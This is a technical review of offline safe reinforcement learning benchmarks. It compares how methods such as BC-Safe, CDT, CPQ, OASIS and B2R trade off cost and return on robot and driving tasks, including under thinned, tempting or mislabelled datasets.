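Only BC-Safe has an average normalized cost below 1 in all three task groups, and it passes ten more tasks than any other method. This is awkward for the field because BC-Safe is ordinary behavior cloning trained only on safe trajectories. Its weakness is return, which averages 0.18 on MetaDrive, less than half of what BC-All and CDT get.

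CDT is the only serious rival to BC-Safe. Its average cost is just over the limit on the two groups of robot tasks, and its return is higher than BC-Safe's in every group. Under Liu and colleagues' rule of safety first and return second, CDT wins 18 of the 38 tasks and BC-Safe wins 15. They tie on one, and neither stays within the cost limit on the other four. CDT therefore beats BC-Safe on slightly fewer than half of the tasks, although Liu and colleagues write that it does so in most.

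Those four tasks are PointButton2, BallRun and both of Safety-Gymnasium's CarCircle tasks. None of the other five methods passes them either.

CPQ passes 20 tasks, but in 14 of them its normalized return is 0.04 or less, and on AntVelocity it is −1.01. All nine of its MetaDrive policies pass with negative returns, meaning they did worse than the worst recorded trajectory. The most likely explanation, as described above, is a cost critic so pessimistic that almost no action has any value. BEAR-Lag also passes all nine driving tasks, with returns between −0.03 and 0.11.

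### Cost and return without an exchange rate

In the task-by-task results, a method's level of risk varies from one task to another. This makes it harder to use the scores to choose a low-risk method for a hospital or a higher-risk one for a warehouse.

CPQ almost stops the car on MetaDrive, but on CarButton2, where a robot car must press the right button without touching hazards, it has a return of 0.37 and a cost of 12.51. On the same task, BC-Safe has a cost of 0.63 but a return of only −0.01.

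BCQ-Lag's cost varies as much within the Velocity tasks alone. It is 18.21 on HalfCheetahVelocity and 0.17 on Walker2dVelocity. On HalfCheetahVelocity, BCQ-Lag's return of 1.05 is only slightly higher than CDT's 1.00, and CDT's cost is 0.01.

Sometimes the extra cost comes with a lower return. On CarRun, imitating the full dataset (BC-All) is safe, with a return of 0.97 and a cost of 0.33, while BEAR-Lag has a return of 0.68 and a cost of 7.78. On BallRun, BEAR-Lag has a return of −0.47 and a cost of 5.03, both worse than the results of imitating only the safe trajectories.

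Some of these costs are higher than any in the data. If every test episode on a Safety-Gymnasium task had a cost of 300, the maximum in any of the Velocity, Goal, Button or Push datasets, the normalized costs at limits of 20, 40 and 80 would be 15, 7.5 and 3.75, for an average of 8.75. CPQ's 12.51 on CarButton2 and BCQ-Lag's 18.21 on HalfCheetahVelocity are well above that, so at least some of their policies incurred more cost than any recorded trajectory. The same holds for BEAR-Lag on CarRun, where the dataset's maximum cost of 40 would give an average of 2.33.

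A user with only the log could not have predicted this from its worst episode. Checking the log for catastrophic events is therefore a poor way to judge how a policy trained on it will behave.

### Is the cost critic to blame?

Liu and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the cost critic, which they say leads to risky policies when it underestimates cost and cautious ones when it overestimates cost. They apply this explanation mainly to the critic-based methods, though they also list COptiDICE as inconsistent.

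BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag probably fail to meet their limits because they rely on estimated costs. FSRL's experts use the same PID rule with measured costs and, according to FSRL's developers, mostly meet their limits.

Guo and colleagues also explain why the estimates may be too low. Suppose three actions all have a true future cost of 5, and the critic estimates their costs as 3, 5 and 7. The errors average zero, but a policy that favors low cost will choose the action with the estimate of 3. This bias can build up from one training target to the next.

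The benchmark's results don't prove the diagnosis, however. The main text reports the return and cost of the finished policies but doesn't compare the critics' estimates with the measured costs. So a reader can't tell whether BCQ-Lag's critic on HalfCheetahVelocity estimated a cost near the limit, as the explanation requires, or a very high cost that training the policy failed to reduce, which would need a different fix.

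The explanation is also hard to refute with final scores alone. It attributes a cost that is too high to underestimation and a return that is too low to overestimation, so almost any bad result fits.

Methods without a cost critic fail as well. BC-All's cost of 13.10 on HalfCheetahVelocity is also too high for the data's maximum to explain. BC-All isn't designed to respect the limit, so its failure is not evidence against the critic-based methods, but it does show that copying errors alone can take a policy outside the range of the data. COptiDICE's result is more informative because it is designed to respect the limit. It doesn't use a critic to estimate the cost of unlogged actions, yet it passes only eight tasks, as many as BCQ-Lag. Estimating cost by reweighting the log may be just as difficult as using a critic, or the copying step may be the weak point.

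Anyone with the simulator could easily test this directly by training BCQ-Lag twice, changing only whether λ is updated from the critic's usual cost estimate or from the measured cost. If the version using measured cost met the limits, the level of the critic's estimates would be the problem. Guo and colleagues describe a hybrid form of their own method that measures cost from a limited number of simulator runs, so a way to do this already exists.

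Liu and colleagues' second explanation is episode length. They note that many methods fail on Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks but stay within the limit on Bullet-Safety-Gym's, although the tasks are defined in nearly identical ways, and they attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps.

The two simulators do differ, but by less than this suggests. Each has four Circle tasks, so the seven methods give 28 results per simulator. Nine of the 28 pass on Bullet-Safety-Gym and four pass on Safety-Gymnasium. BC-All, BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE fail every Circle task in both simulators. The comparison is cleanest for the car, whose normalized costs are as follows.

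| Method | Bullet CarCircle | Safety-Gymnasium CarCircle1 | Safety-Gymnasium CarCircle2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 3.74 | 4.39 | 6.44 |
| BC-Safe | 0.84 | 1.38 | 3.38 |
| CDT | 0.95 | 1.73 | 2.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1.89 | 5.25 | 6.58 |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.18 | 5.46 | 6.82 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 2.29 | 2.69 |
| COptiDICE | 3.14 | 5.72 | 7.99 |

Every method does worse in Safety-Gymnasium, including the two that only imitate the data. This is partly due to the data. The maximum episodic cost is 100 in the Bullet dataset, 2.5 times the loosest limit, and 250 or 400 in the two Safety-Gymnasium datasets, 3 to 5 times the loosest limit. A learner that stays near the data will therefore have a higher normalized cost in Safety-Gymnasium even if episode length has no effect.

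Longer episodes don't necessarily make the critic's task harder either. By Guo and colleagues' conversion with γ = 0.99, the tightest limit becomes about 3.3 for Bullet's 300-step episodes and 4 for Safety-Gymnasium's 500-step ones, so a critic error of 1 is slightly less serious in the longer task. Longer episodes do give copying errors more time to accumulate, which could explain some of BC-Safe's trouble. Separating these causes would require changing the episode length within one simulator and collecting new data, which the paper doesn't do.

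### The 2023 and 2024 tables

Liu and colleagues report the same experiments in a preprint and a journal paper. The preprint's main text shows results for 23 representative tasks and leaves the full set of 38 to the appendix. The journal version has all 38 in the main text, with standard deviations.

Text copies of the two versions appear to give different returns for CPQ on Bullet CarCircle, 0.03 in the preprint's 23-task table and 0.71 in the journal table. The cost is 0.33 in both. This would be a large revision, from a policy that hardly moves to one that nearly matches CDT.

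The correct figure is 0.71, which appears in the preprint's appendix and is confirmed by the averages in its shorter table. CPQ's other four returns in that table are 0.00, 0.03, −0.22 and 0.33. With 0.71 the five average 0.17, as printed, but with 0.03 they would average 0.03. The row above, for AntRun, also has a return of 0.03, so the wrong value was probably copied from that row by mistake, either in the paper or when the PDF was converted to text.

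The choice of tasks matters more. In the 23-task table, no method has an average cost below 1 in all three groups, because BC-Safe averages 1.20 on MetaDrive. That group has only three tasks, on which BC-Safe's costs are 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25, the last on hard roads with sparse traffic. The full table has nine MetaDrive tasks, including this outlier, and BC-Safe's average falls to 0.58. Whether BC-Safe averages below 1 in all three groups therefore depends on which tasks are included, but its lead in the number of tasks passed does not depend on this outlier.

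In the preprint's appendix, Liu and colleagues write that BC-Safe keeps its cost below 1 across all tasks, but the table beside this claim has seven exceptions. The wording is also more careful in the journal version, where they write that BC-Safe satisfies most safety requirements, which fits the results.

### Are later methods steadier?

Later papers often report that their own method did best on every DSRL task they tested, as Hu and colleagues did. Koirala and colleagues tested their method, LSPC, on 28 tasks at the benchmark's three cost limits, with three seeds. LSPC is a useful comparison because it changes both the critic and the policy.

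LSPC's critics evaluate only logged actions. Each critic estimates Q(s, a) for those actions and V(s) for the state. The cost target, c + γ Vc(s′), requires the next state but no new action, so LSPC avoids the extrapolation that causes problems for BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag.

The state estimate uses an asymmetric loss. For cost, errors have a weight of 0.7 where Vc is above Qc and 0.3 where it is below. If two equally common logged actions have future costs of 0 and 10, the ordinary average is 5, but this loss gives an estimate of 3. Koirala and colleagues say the loss is meant to discourage underestimates of cost. As printed, it does the opposite, because it pulls the estimate towards the state's lower-cost actions. However, they also train two versions of Qc and use the higher estimate, which does guard against underestimation.

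The lopsided loss still makes the policy more careful, by a different route. In the next stage, LSPC trains a generator network to copy logged actions with the weight

exp(2 (Vc(s) − Qc(s, a)))

so an action whose future cost is 1 below the state's estimate has a weight of about 7.4, and one whose cost is 1 above has a weight of about 0.14. A lower Vc leaves only the cheapest actions with large weights. On the driving tasks, Koirala and colleagues also give zero weight to any step whose cost exceeds 0.02.

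The generator turns a state and a list of 32 numbers into an action. Numbers near zero produce typical safe actions, and numbers far from zero produce unusual ones. LSPC therefore restricts each number to a narrow interval around zero, usually −0.25 to 0.25. The cautious version, LSPC-S, draws the numbers at random from this interval. LSPC-O adds a network that picks numbers from the interval to maximize return.

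The table compares LSPC-O's normalized return and cost with those of the two strongest baselines on the same 28 tasks.

| Group | BC-Safe | CDT | LSPC-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.29 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, 11 tasks | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.40 / 0.27 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.54 / 0.20 |

LSPC-O's average cost is below 1 on all 28 tasks, with a maximum of 0.62. By the benchmark's measure, it is much steadier than any of the seven earlier methods. Its return is four times BC-Safe's on MetaDrive, but only 0.02 higher in each group of robot tasks. On the two CarButton tasks, its returns are −0.01 and −0.12, so it keeps its cost below 1 there by making almost no progress on the task.

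The ten missing tasks are the eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot and the two with the car on a circle. They include three of the four tasks on which all seven of OSRL's methods failed, so the perfect record leaves out most of the hardest cases. Koirala and colleagues also copied nearly all the baseline scores from the benchmark paper rather than rerunning the methods, and they widened the interval to ±0.6 on seven of the eight Bullet tasks to improve return.

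LSPC doesn't use the cost limit in training. It learns one level of caution, which the interval controls, and the researchers test the resulting policy against all three limits. This makes low costs easier to achieve, but the policy can't adjust to use the extra allowance when the limit is loose, which partly explains the low average costs of 0.20 to 0.29.

Guo and colleagues keep the limit in the training loop and address underestimation directly. Their method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model to imitate the logged behaviour. A diffusion model turns random noise into an action in many small steps. It can represent a mixture of very different controllers, but it is slow to run. DRCORL therefore trains a small, fast policy and uses the diffusion model only during training, to penalize actions that are unlikely in the log.

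DRCORL estimates cost by training several critics and adding k times their standard deviation to their average. If five critics estimate episodic costs of 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22, the average is 18, which is under a limit of 20. With k = 1, the estimate rises to about 20.8, which exceeds the limit. The added margin is larger where the critics disagree, which tends to happen where data are scarce.

DRCORL then uses the cautious estimate to choose each training step. It trains the policy to increase return when the estimate is well below the limit, and to reduce cost when it is well above. Near the limit, it does both. If the two changes conflict, DRCORL removes from each the part that opposes the other before averaging them.

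DRCORL passes all of the four Velocity tasks it was tested on, with returns of 0.68 to 0.88 and costs of 0.00 to 0.89. This test is much smaller than the benchmark's, with four tasks of one kind and a single cost limit of 10 in the main comparison. A separate experiment with limits of 10, 20 and 30 also found no violations. It is an open question whether DRCORL would do as well on the Button or Circle tasks, where the earlier methods failed most often.

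The baseline scores in Guo and colleagues' comparison differ sharply from the benchmark's. On HalfCheetahVelocity, CDT has a return of 0.48 and a cost of 3.65, against 1.00 and 0.01 in the benchmark paper. CPQ has 0.71 and 14.7, against 0.29 and 0.74. The tighter cost limit must account for some of the difference, and Guo and colleagues say they ran CDT with the benchmark's default settings and no further tuning. But the tighter limit can't explain BEAR-Lag's cost on HopperVelocity, which is 124 times the limit and implies an episodic cost above 1,200. Episodes there last at most 1,000 steps, so the figure is impossible if each step over the speed limit adds a cost of 1, as is standard for these tasks. A new method's lead over baselines with scores like these is weak evidence of steadiness, even on shared data.

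## What changes when the data are thinned, skewed or corrupted

All the scores so far come from full DSRL datasets, which usually have correct labels and trajectories on both sides of the cost limit. A company's own log may be short, record mostly reckless behaviour, or be wrongly labelled. DSRL therefore includes three filters that damage a dataset in a controlled way.

The density filter reduces the number of trajectories. The discarding filter deletes every trajectory whose return and cost both fall within ranges the user sets. The noise filter picks a share α of the high-cost trajectories and relabels them with a total cost below the limit and a high return. Users can combine the filters, and the same settings always give the same dataset, so two groups can test on identical data. Liu and colleagues tried each filter on the Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but not the driving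 tasks, and plotted average return and cost for each suite.

### Fewer trajectories

Most methods had lower cost when trained on a larger share of the trajectories. The drop was largest for BCQ-Lag and CPQ, while CDT's cost changed little.

That pattern fits the earlier account of cost critics, because a thinner dataset makes the critics of BCQ-Lag and CPQ extrapolate more often. Liu and colleagues did not measure the critics' errors, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Copying methods can also do worse on thin data. Deleting trajectories evenly doesn't change the average cost of the behaviour being copied, but it makes the copy less accurate, and small errors can take a robot out of bounds.

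The same percentage of a dataset can be a very different amount of data in different tasks. A tenth of the CarRun dataset is 65 trajectories and at most 13,000 steps. A tenth of AntCircle is 573 trajectories and up to 286,000 steps, although the ant is also much harder to control. An average over a suite can show that more data helps, but not whether 65 trajectories are enough for a particular task.

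### Tempting data

Liu and colleagues used the discarding filter to make two kinds of dataset. For the "tempting" dataset, they removed the top half of returns among trajectories in the lower half of the cost range. This left safe trajectories with low returns and risky trajectories, some with high returns. For the "low-reward" dataset, they did the same to trajectories in the upper half of the cost range.

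To see why the tempting version is hard, suppose a driving log has four groups of 100 trajectories and the cost limit is 20. The last column is what a learner maximizes if it subtracts λ = 3 for each unit of cost.

| Group | Return | Episodic cost | Return − 3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and careful | 200 | 10 | 170 |
| Fast and careful | 300 | 15 | 255 |
| Slow and reckless | 250 | 70 | 40 |
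| Fast and reckless | 450 | 80 | 210 |

With all four groups in the data, a learner with this penalty weight picks the fast and careful driving, which is safe. The filter removes exactly that group. The best remaining score is 210, so the same learner now picks the fast and reckless driving, at four times the safety limit.

The learner can raise λ, the weight on cost, to compensate. Careful driving wins once λ passes 2.3 on the full log, but λ has to pass 3.6 on the tempting log. If the critic underestimates the cost of fast and reckless driving as 60, λ has to reach 5. Most offline learners also penalize straying from the data, and two thirds of the data now come from reckless driving, up from half.

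Imitation learning shifts the same way, even though it uses no cost penalties. When the filter removes the fast and careful trajectories, the dataset's average cost rises from about 44 to 53, and the cost of a policy that imitates every trajectory rises with it. A policy that imitates only the safe trajectories stays safe, but its return drops from 250 to 200.

Removing the fast and reckless group instead lowers the average cost to about 32 and leaves a safe group with the highest return, so even a learner that ignored cost would make the right choice.

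The experimental results mostly match the example. The tempting datasets usually raised both cost and return on the Bullet tasks, and the low-reward datasets tended to lower cost.

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024), from a group that overlaps with DSRL's, gives a more general definition, in which a policy is tempting if its expected return is higher than that of the best policy within the cost limit. Such a policy must break the limit, or it would itself be the best. A conservative policy has both a lower return and a lower cost than the best safe policy. Datasets are labelled by the policy that produced them, so the same dataset can be tempting at a limit of 20 and conservative at a limit of 100.

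### How the baselines do on tempting data

Yao and colleagues made tempting versions of six Bullet datasets (a ball, a car and a drone, each on Run and Circle), set the limit to 20, and trained the usual baselines with three seeds. They also trained FISOR, which looks for states from which a policy can avoid all violations. The averages below come from their per-task results. Yao and colleagues divide return by the highest return in the data without subtracting the lowest, so these returns are not on the same scale as DSRL's.

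| Method | Average return | Average cost | Tasks passed, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.71 | 2.71 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.78 | 3.21 | 0 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.65 | 4.38 | 0 |
| CPQ | 0.34 | 1.51 | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 0.64 | 2.30 | 2 |
| CDT | 0.63 | 2.44 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.41 | 0.48 | 5 |
| OASIS | 0.55 | 0.53 | 6 |

CDT barely reacted to thinner data and passed four of these six tasks on the full datasets, but here it passes only CarRun. On DroneRun its normalized cost rises from 0.79 on the full data to 7.56. That is an episodic cost of about 151, while no trajectory in the full dataset costs more than 140. The full-data scores average over three cost limits rather than one, but that can't account for so large a change. So a method can tolerate losing trajectories at random and still fail when it loses the ones it most depends on.

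Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theoretical reason. They show that, given unlimited data and a perfect fit, the gap between CDT's target return or cost and the result is at most

K ε (1/p + 2) H²

where p is the smallest probability, over starting states, that the behaviour policy hits exactly that return and cost. H is the episode length, K is a constant, and ε is the chance at each step that the reward, cost or next state departs from a fixed rule. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound grows 8.5 times. Deleting the high-return, low-cost trajectories pushes p towards zero for the very targets a user would ask for.

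The bound is too loose to predict a score. With ε = 0.001, p = 0.1 and 300 steps, it comes to 1,080 K, while an episode in CarCircle can't cost more than 300. As printed, the cost half limits how far cost can fall below its target, but the danger is in exceeding the target. The same reasoning probably covers both directions. The bound still suggests that low coverage should do most harm where chance plays a large part, because p hardly matters when ε is zero.

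### Generating the missing trajectories

One remedy is to give the good trajectories more weight in training. Yao and colleagues found that this works when the dataset covers the whole plot, but not on tempting data. In the example above, reweighting can't restore the fast and careful group because those trajectories are no longer in the dataset.

OASIS generates new data instead, in four steps.

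1. Train a diffusion model on short stretches of logged states, each with its own return and cost as a condition. Training sometimes blanks out the condition, so the model also learns to generate stretches without one.
2. Train three smaller models on the same log. One infers the action that leads from one state to the next, and the others predict the reward and the cost.
3. Start from a real logged state, fill the rest of the stretch with random noise, and remove the noise in steps, asking for a cost at or below the limit and a good return. Then fill in the actions, rewards and costs.
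4. Train BCQ-Lag on the generated data.

At each step of noise removal, the model computes

ε = ε₀ + w (ε₁ − ε₀)

where ε₀ is its estimate of the noise without the condition, ε₁ is its estimate with the condition, and w sets how strongly the condition counts. (This ε is not the ε in the bound above.)

The length of the stretches probably explains why this can work. A reckless lap of CarCircle exceeds the cost limit overall, but the car collects reward without incurring cost while it stays between the boundaries. The log therefore contains fast, safe stretches even when no full trajectory is both fast and safe. This is the stitching that Xu and colleagues hoped for, done on the data before policy training.

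BCQ-Lag passes none of the six tasks when trained directly on the tempting data, but all six when trained on data generated by OASIS. Yao and colleagues also tried a simpler generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, but it produced much the same data whatever condition they set, and BCQ-Lag trained on its output passed only one task.

OASIS has the highest return of any safe method on five of the six tasks. The exception is CarRun, where CDT is also safe and has a return of 0.96 against OASIS's 0.85. On DroneRun, OASIS is the only safe method, but its return is 0.13.

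Yao and colleagues report that OASIS learns a good BallCircle policy from a generated dataset less than 2% of the usual size, while the baselines get much worse when given only a small random sample of the original log. The experiment shows that a few good trajectories can replace many poor ones in the last stage of training. But because the generator had already learned from the original log, the experiment doesn't show that OASIS would work for someone with a short log.

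They also call the method robust to the number of denoising steps. Return barely changes between 10, 20 and 40 steps, but cost goes from 0.72 to 0.45 to 0.99 on BallCircle and from 0.16 to 0.79 to 0.00 on BallRun. All six costs are below the limit of 1, one by only 0.01, but choosing the best setting would require a simulator.

### Logs with no violations

A careful operator's log may have no violations. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* by removing all unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium datasets in DSRL. They set the cost limit to 0 for the methods that take one. They counted a policy as safe if its episodic cost was at most 10, so a normalized cost of 1 here means a cost of 10.

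| Method | Average return | Average cost | Tasks passed, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

Training policies to copy data that contain no violations led to an average cost of 44. CCAC, the critic-based method in the comparison, passed three tasks, with returns of 0.00, −1.51 and −1.01.

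LSPC's average cost was much higher without the unsafe data. On the eleven of these tasks that Koirala and colleagues also tested, its average cost on the full data was 0.27 by DSRL's measure, or about 9 per episode. Without the unsafe data it was about 77, or 39 excluding HalfCheetahVelocity, where it was 455. The two groups ran separate experiments, so a small difference would mean little, but this one is large.

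Xue and colleagues attribute the problem to states that are safe now but lead to a violation whatever the policy does next. Suppose a robot heads for a wall and an engineer stops it just before it hits. The log records no cost, so a learner treats the approach to the wall as good behaviour, even though no engineer will be there to stop the robot at deployment.

Xue and colleagues removed both high-return and low-return violations, while the low-reward experiment removed only high-return ones. This difference explains why their result seems to contradict that experiment, in which removing high-cost trajectories lowered cost. High-return violations reward the learner for unsafe behavior, while low-return violations show it what to avoid, and the low-reward experiment kept many of the latter.

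The proposed remedy, PROCO, creates artificial violations. A large language model turns a written description of the safety rule into a cost function meant to be stricter than the rule. PROCO checks this function against 100 real unsafe samples, so it still needs some unsafe data. It then learns a model of the robot's motion from the log, simulates short continuations, and keeps those that break the stricter rule as examples of what to avoid. Adding PROCO to FISOR lowers its average cost from 10.70 to 0.60, but also lowers its return from 0.50 to 0.14.

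Xue and colleagues also put back 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the unsafe data. As the share grew, PROCO's return stayed about the same and its cost rose moderately, possibly because the policy partly copies the unsafe data. FISOR alone was much less safe than PROCO when unsafe data were scarce. The choice became a trade-off only when all the unsafe data were back, with FISOR alone giving more return and PROCO more safety. Tests on the full DSRL datasets can therefore miss how unsafe a method becomes when unsafe data are scarce, as they would be in a careful operator's log.

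### Wrong labels

The noise filter tests what happens when a reckless trajectory looks safe and rewarding. Liu and colleagues set the noise level α to 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%, and found that several methods got much worse. They single out CPQ, whose return on Safety-Gymnasium fell substantially while its cost rose.

CPQ's lower return and higher cost suggest that the false labels damaged learning more generally. If they had only made the policy take more risks, its return should have risen with its cost. The damage may occur because similar actions have a high cost in most trajectories and a low cost in a few, and the critic can't fit both. Even the 0% setting has some of this problem, since the Goal, Button and Push datasets already contain episodes whose cost was low by luck.

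A small share of wrong labels can become a large share of the training data when a learner copies only the trajectories labelled safe. Suppose 200 of 1,000 trajectories are within a cost limit of 20, with an average cost of 10, and the other 800 have an average cost of 60. Mislabelling 10% of the costly trajectories as safe adds 80 to the learner's data. These make up 29% of the 280 trajectories it now copies and raise the average cost to about 24, so even a perfect copy would exceed the limit. BC-All is unaffected because it doesn't use the labels, though it was unsafe to begin with. OASIS could introduce such errors because it uses a learned model to label its generated data.

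*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes two tests of label errors in HighwayEnv, a highway driving simulator. In these tests, the label of an unsafe trajectory marks only the step where it became unsafe. One test moves that mark by up to 15 steps in either direction. The other flips the safety labels of a random 20% of trajectories, so some safe trajectories are also labeled unsafe, which DSRL's filter never does. Both tests keep the cost budget chosen with clean labels, so that retuning can't mask the effect of the errors.

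Even when labels of this kind were correct, a cost critic trained directly on them predicted almost no cost for a car already dangerously close to another vehicle, because the label appears only at the end. The method in that paper spreads the cost back over the approach, and its critic's estimate rises gradually as the car gets closer.

Other logs don't record a cost for each step and only have a few trajectories marked as bad. *OSIL* (2026) studies this case on six DSRL tasks, using a few trajectories marked as high-return and high-cost and a large unmarked set of varying cost. It infers a cost model from the two sets and then learns by imitation. The paper reports that OSIL beat the other methods at every number of marked trajectories tested.

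### What the filters can't change

DSRL's filters select or relabel existing trajectories, so they can't add a state that none of the original controllers reached. They also can't isolate one controller's data, because the arrays don't record which controller produced each step. The three years of warehouse logs from one cautious operator, described earlier, would repeat much the same movements thousands of times. A low-cost rectangle of the cost-return plot instead contains episodes from many controllers, including unsafe ones that happened to incur little cost in those episodes, so it probably covers more states and actions than a real cautious log would.

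The rule that assigns cost also stays the same throughout. If a hospital changed its definition of an adverse event, every trajectory in its log would need its cost recomputed, and some treatments previously classed as safe would count as violations. Relabelling 10% of the high-cost trajectories doesn't test the effect of such a change.

The filters also leave the simulator unchanged, so each trained policy runs with the same friction and sensors as when its data were collected. Liu and colleagues warn of overfitting to their three simulators. A simple test would be to train on the unmodified CarCircle data, then lower the friction of the simulated ground before measuring the policy's cost.

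## Policies that take the cost limit as an input

A cost limit can change after training. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a crop-spraying drone. Its reward is the area it covers and its cost is the battery power it uses, so its limit depends on how much charge it has that day. Of the OSRL methods that use a limit, only CDT can adapt to such changes without retraining, because it takes the limit as an input.

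### One episode with CDT

CDT is a transformer that reads the last few steps of an episode and predicts the next action. Along with the states and actions, it reads two numbers at every step, the return still wanted and the cost allowance left. In training, these are set to the reward and cost that the logged episode went on to accumulate. If a logged driver went on to collect 190 more reward at a further cost of 14, the network learns to copy that driver's action when the two inputs are 190 and 14.

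At deployment, the user sets the target return and the cost limit for the first step. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target return and the cost just incurred from the limit. Suppose the user asks for a return of 300 with a cost limit of 20, and each step over the speed limit costs 1. After one such step, the limit becomes 19 and the target return becomes 300 minus the reward from that step.

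| After step | Reward since last row | Cost since last row | Return still wanted | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 300 | 20 |
| 100 | 110 | 6 | 190 | 14 |
| 200 | 105 | 9 | 85 | 5 |
| 300 | 80 | 8 | 5 | −3 |

At step 200 the network imitates logged trajectories with a future cost of 5, so the car should slow down. In this episode it slows down too little and finishes with a cost of 23. The procedure never blocks an action for exceeding the allowance. It also lets the allowance fall below zero, and since a logged trajectory can't have a negative future cost, the network then receives an input that was absent from its training data.

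Subtracting incurred costs from the allowance also requires measuring cost at every step. A speedometer makes this possible in a car, but a hospital may learn of an adverse event days after the treatment, and until then the allowance would be too high.

*CORMA* (2026) describes the same bookkeeping as the standard form of CDT and extends this type of model to several constraints.

### Requests that no trajectory meets

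The requested return and cost can conflict. In the driving log from the last section, the fast and careful drivers had a return of 300 and a cost of 15, and the fast and reckless ones had a return of 450 and a cost of 80. If a user asks for a return of 450 at a cost of 20, the log has no example for the network to copy, and the network might match either the return or the cost.

CDT's data augmentation creates training examples for impossible requests. It picks a random cost between the lowest and highest in the data, and a random return above any recorded at that cost. It then finds the highest-return trajectory within that cost and adds a relabelled copy to the data. For the request of 450 return and 20 cost, it copies a fast and careful trajectory and keeps the states and actions the same. At every step, it adds 150 to the remaining target return and 5 to the remaining cost allowance.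 The network thus learns to respond to an impossible request by imitating the highest-return recorded trajectory within the cost limit, which gives cost priority over return.

In a noisy dataset, the safe trajectory with the highest return may well have got it by luck. CDT therefore removes outliers, then copies trajectories near the best one instead of always copying the best one itself.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests these parts on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost limit of 10. CDT's average normalized cost was 0.72, or 1.54 without the augmentation. An ordinary decision transformer with only a cost input added had a cost of 4.42, so the input alone is not enough. A version of CDT that output a single action instead of a probability distribution over actions had a cost of 4.55, mostly because of CarRun, where its cost was 17.53.

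They also raised the requested return while holding the requested cost fixed. Without augmentation, the actual cost kept rising and eventually passed the limit, while with augmentation it stayed below the limit.

### Limits chosen after training

The main test of CDT's adaptation fixed the requested return and varied the requested cost, with 20 episodes for each of three seeds. The baseline was a behaviour-cloning policy that received the total cost of the trajectory as an extra input. CDT's cost stayed close to the requested cost without exceeding it, and levelled off when the request exceeded the highest cost in the data. The cloned policy adapted to some extent within the range of the data, but beyond that range its cost rose sharply on CarRun and its return fell on other tasks.

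This is good evidence that the input works, though the test was less demanding than "unseen limits" suggests. The augmentation draws costs from the whole range of the data, so a limit inside that range isn't really new to the network. Every logged trajectory already meets a limit above the range, so a policy that stays close to the data will meet it too. The difficult limits are those near or below the lowest costs in the log.

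*SaFormer* (2023) presents a similar method and includes tests with strict cost limits. The tests used three datasets for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and set limits at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the costs in each. SaFormer met 11 of the 12 limits. It missed the 10th-percentile limit on the smallest dataset, where only about 20 of the 202 trajectories had a cost that low.

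### Why the realized cost differs from the request

One reason is randomness. Suppose a car has an allowance of 10 left and can join a motorway at no immediate cost. Half the time traffic is flowing and a careful driver incurs no further cost, but the other half it is jammed and even the most careful driver incurs 20. The average cost is 10, so joining seems to fit the allowance.

After the car joins, subtracting the cost so far leaves a budget of 10 whether traffic is jammed or flowing. In the jam, the car incurs a cost of 20 whatever it does. In flowing traffic, it can use its full budget of 10 by speeding. Its average cost is then 15, even though the remaining budget was calculated correctly at every step. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) make the general point in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that tracking the exact remaining budget enforces a limit when the environment is deterministic but not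 when it is random.

Sparse data is another reason. If the costs of CarCircle's 1,450 trajectories were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 290 trajectories would have a cost of 20 or less, but only about 29 would have a cost within 1 of a limit of 20. Those 29 are the trajectories that most resemble the request at the first step.

Most of those 290 trajectories would suit a user whose limit is 20, but CDT learns a trajectory with a cost of 8 as the answer to a request for 8. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to treating return and cost alike. Missing a return target slightly does little harm, but a cost limit is a maximum. A policy that aims for a cost of exactly 20 and misses slightly in either direction will exceed the limit about half the time.

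### Boundary-to-Region

Su and colleagues' method, B2R, trains the network to read the allowance as "at most". It first discards every trajectory whose cost exceeds κ. It then changes the allowance at every step of the remaining trajectories to

C′ = C + (κ − C(τ))

where C is the cost still to come and C(τ) is the cost of the whole trajectory. With κ = 20, a trajectory with a cost of 8 now starts with an allowance of 20 instead of 8 and ends with 12 instead of 0. The network learns that leaving some of the allowance unspent is fine. B2R also encodes the position of each step differently from CDT, which helped on several tasks.

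CDT's augmentation already includes this shift but applies it only to copies of the best safe trajectories, while B2R applies it to all safe trajectories. When Su and colleagues removed the shift, cost rose on nearly all of the nine tasks they checked, and return hardly changed.

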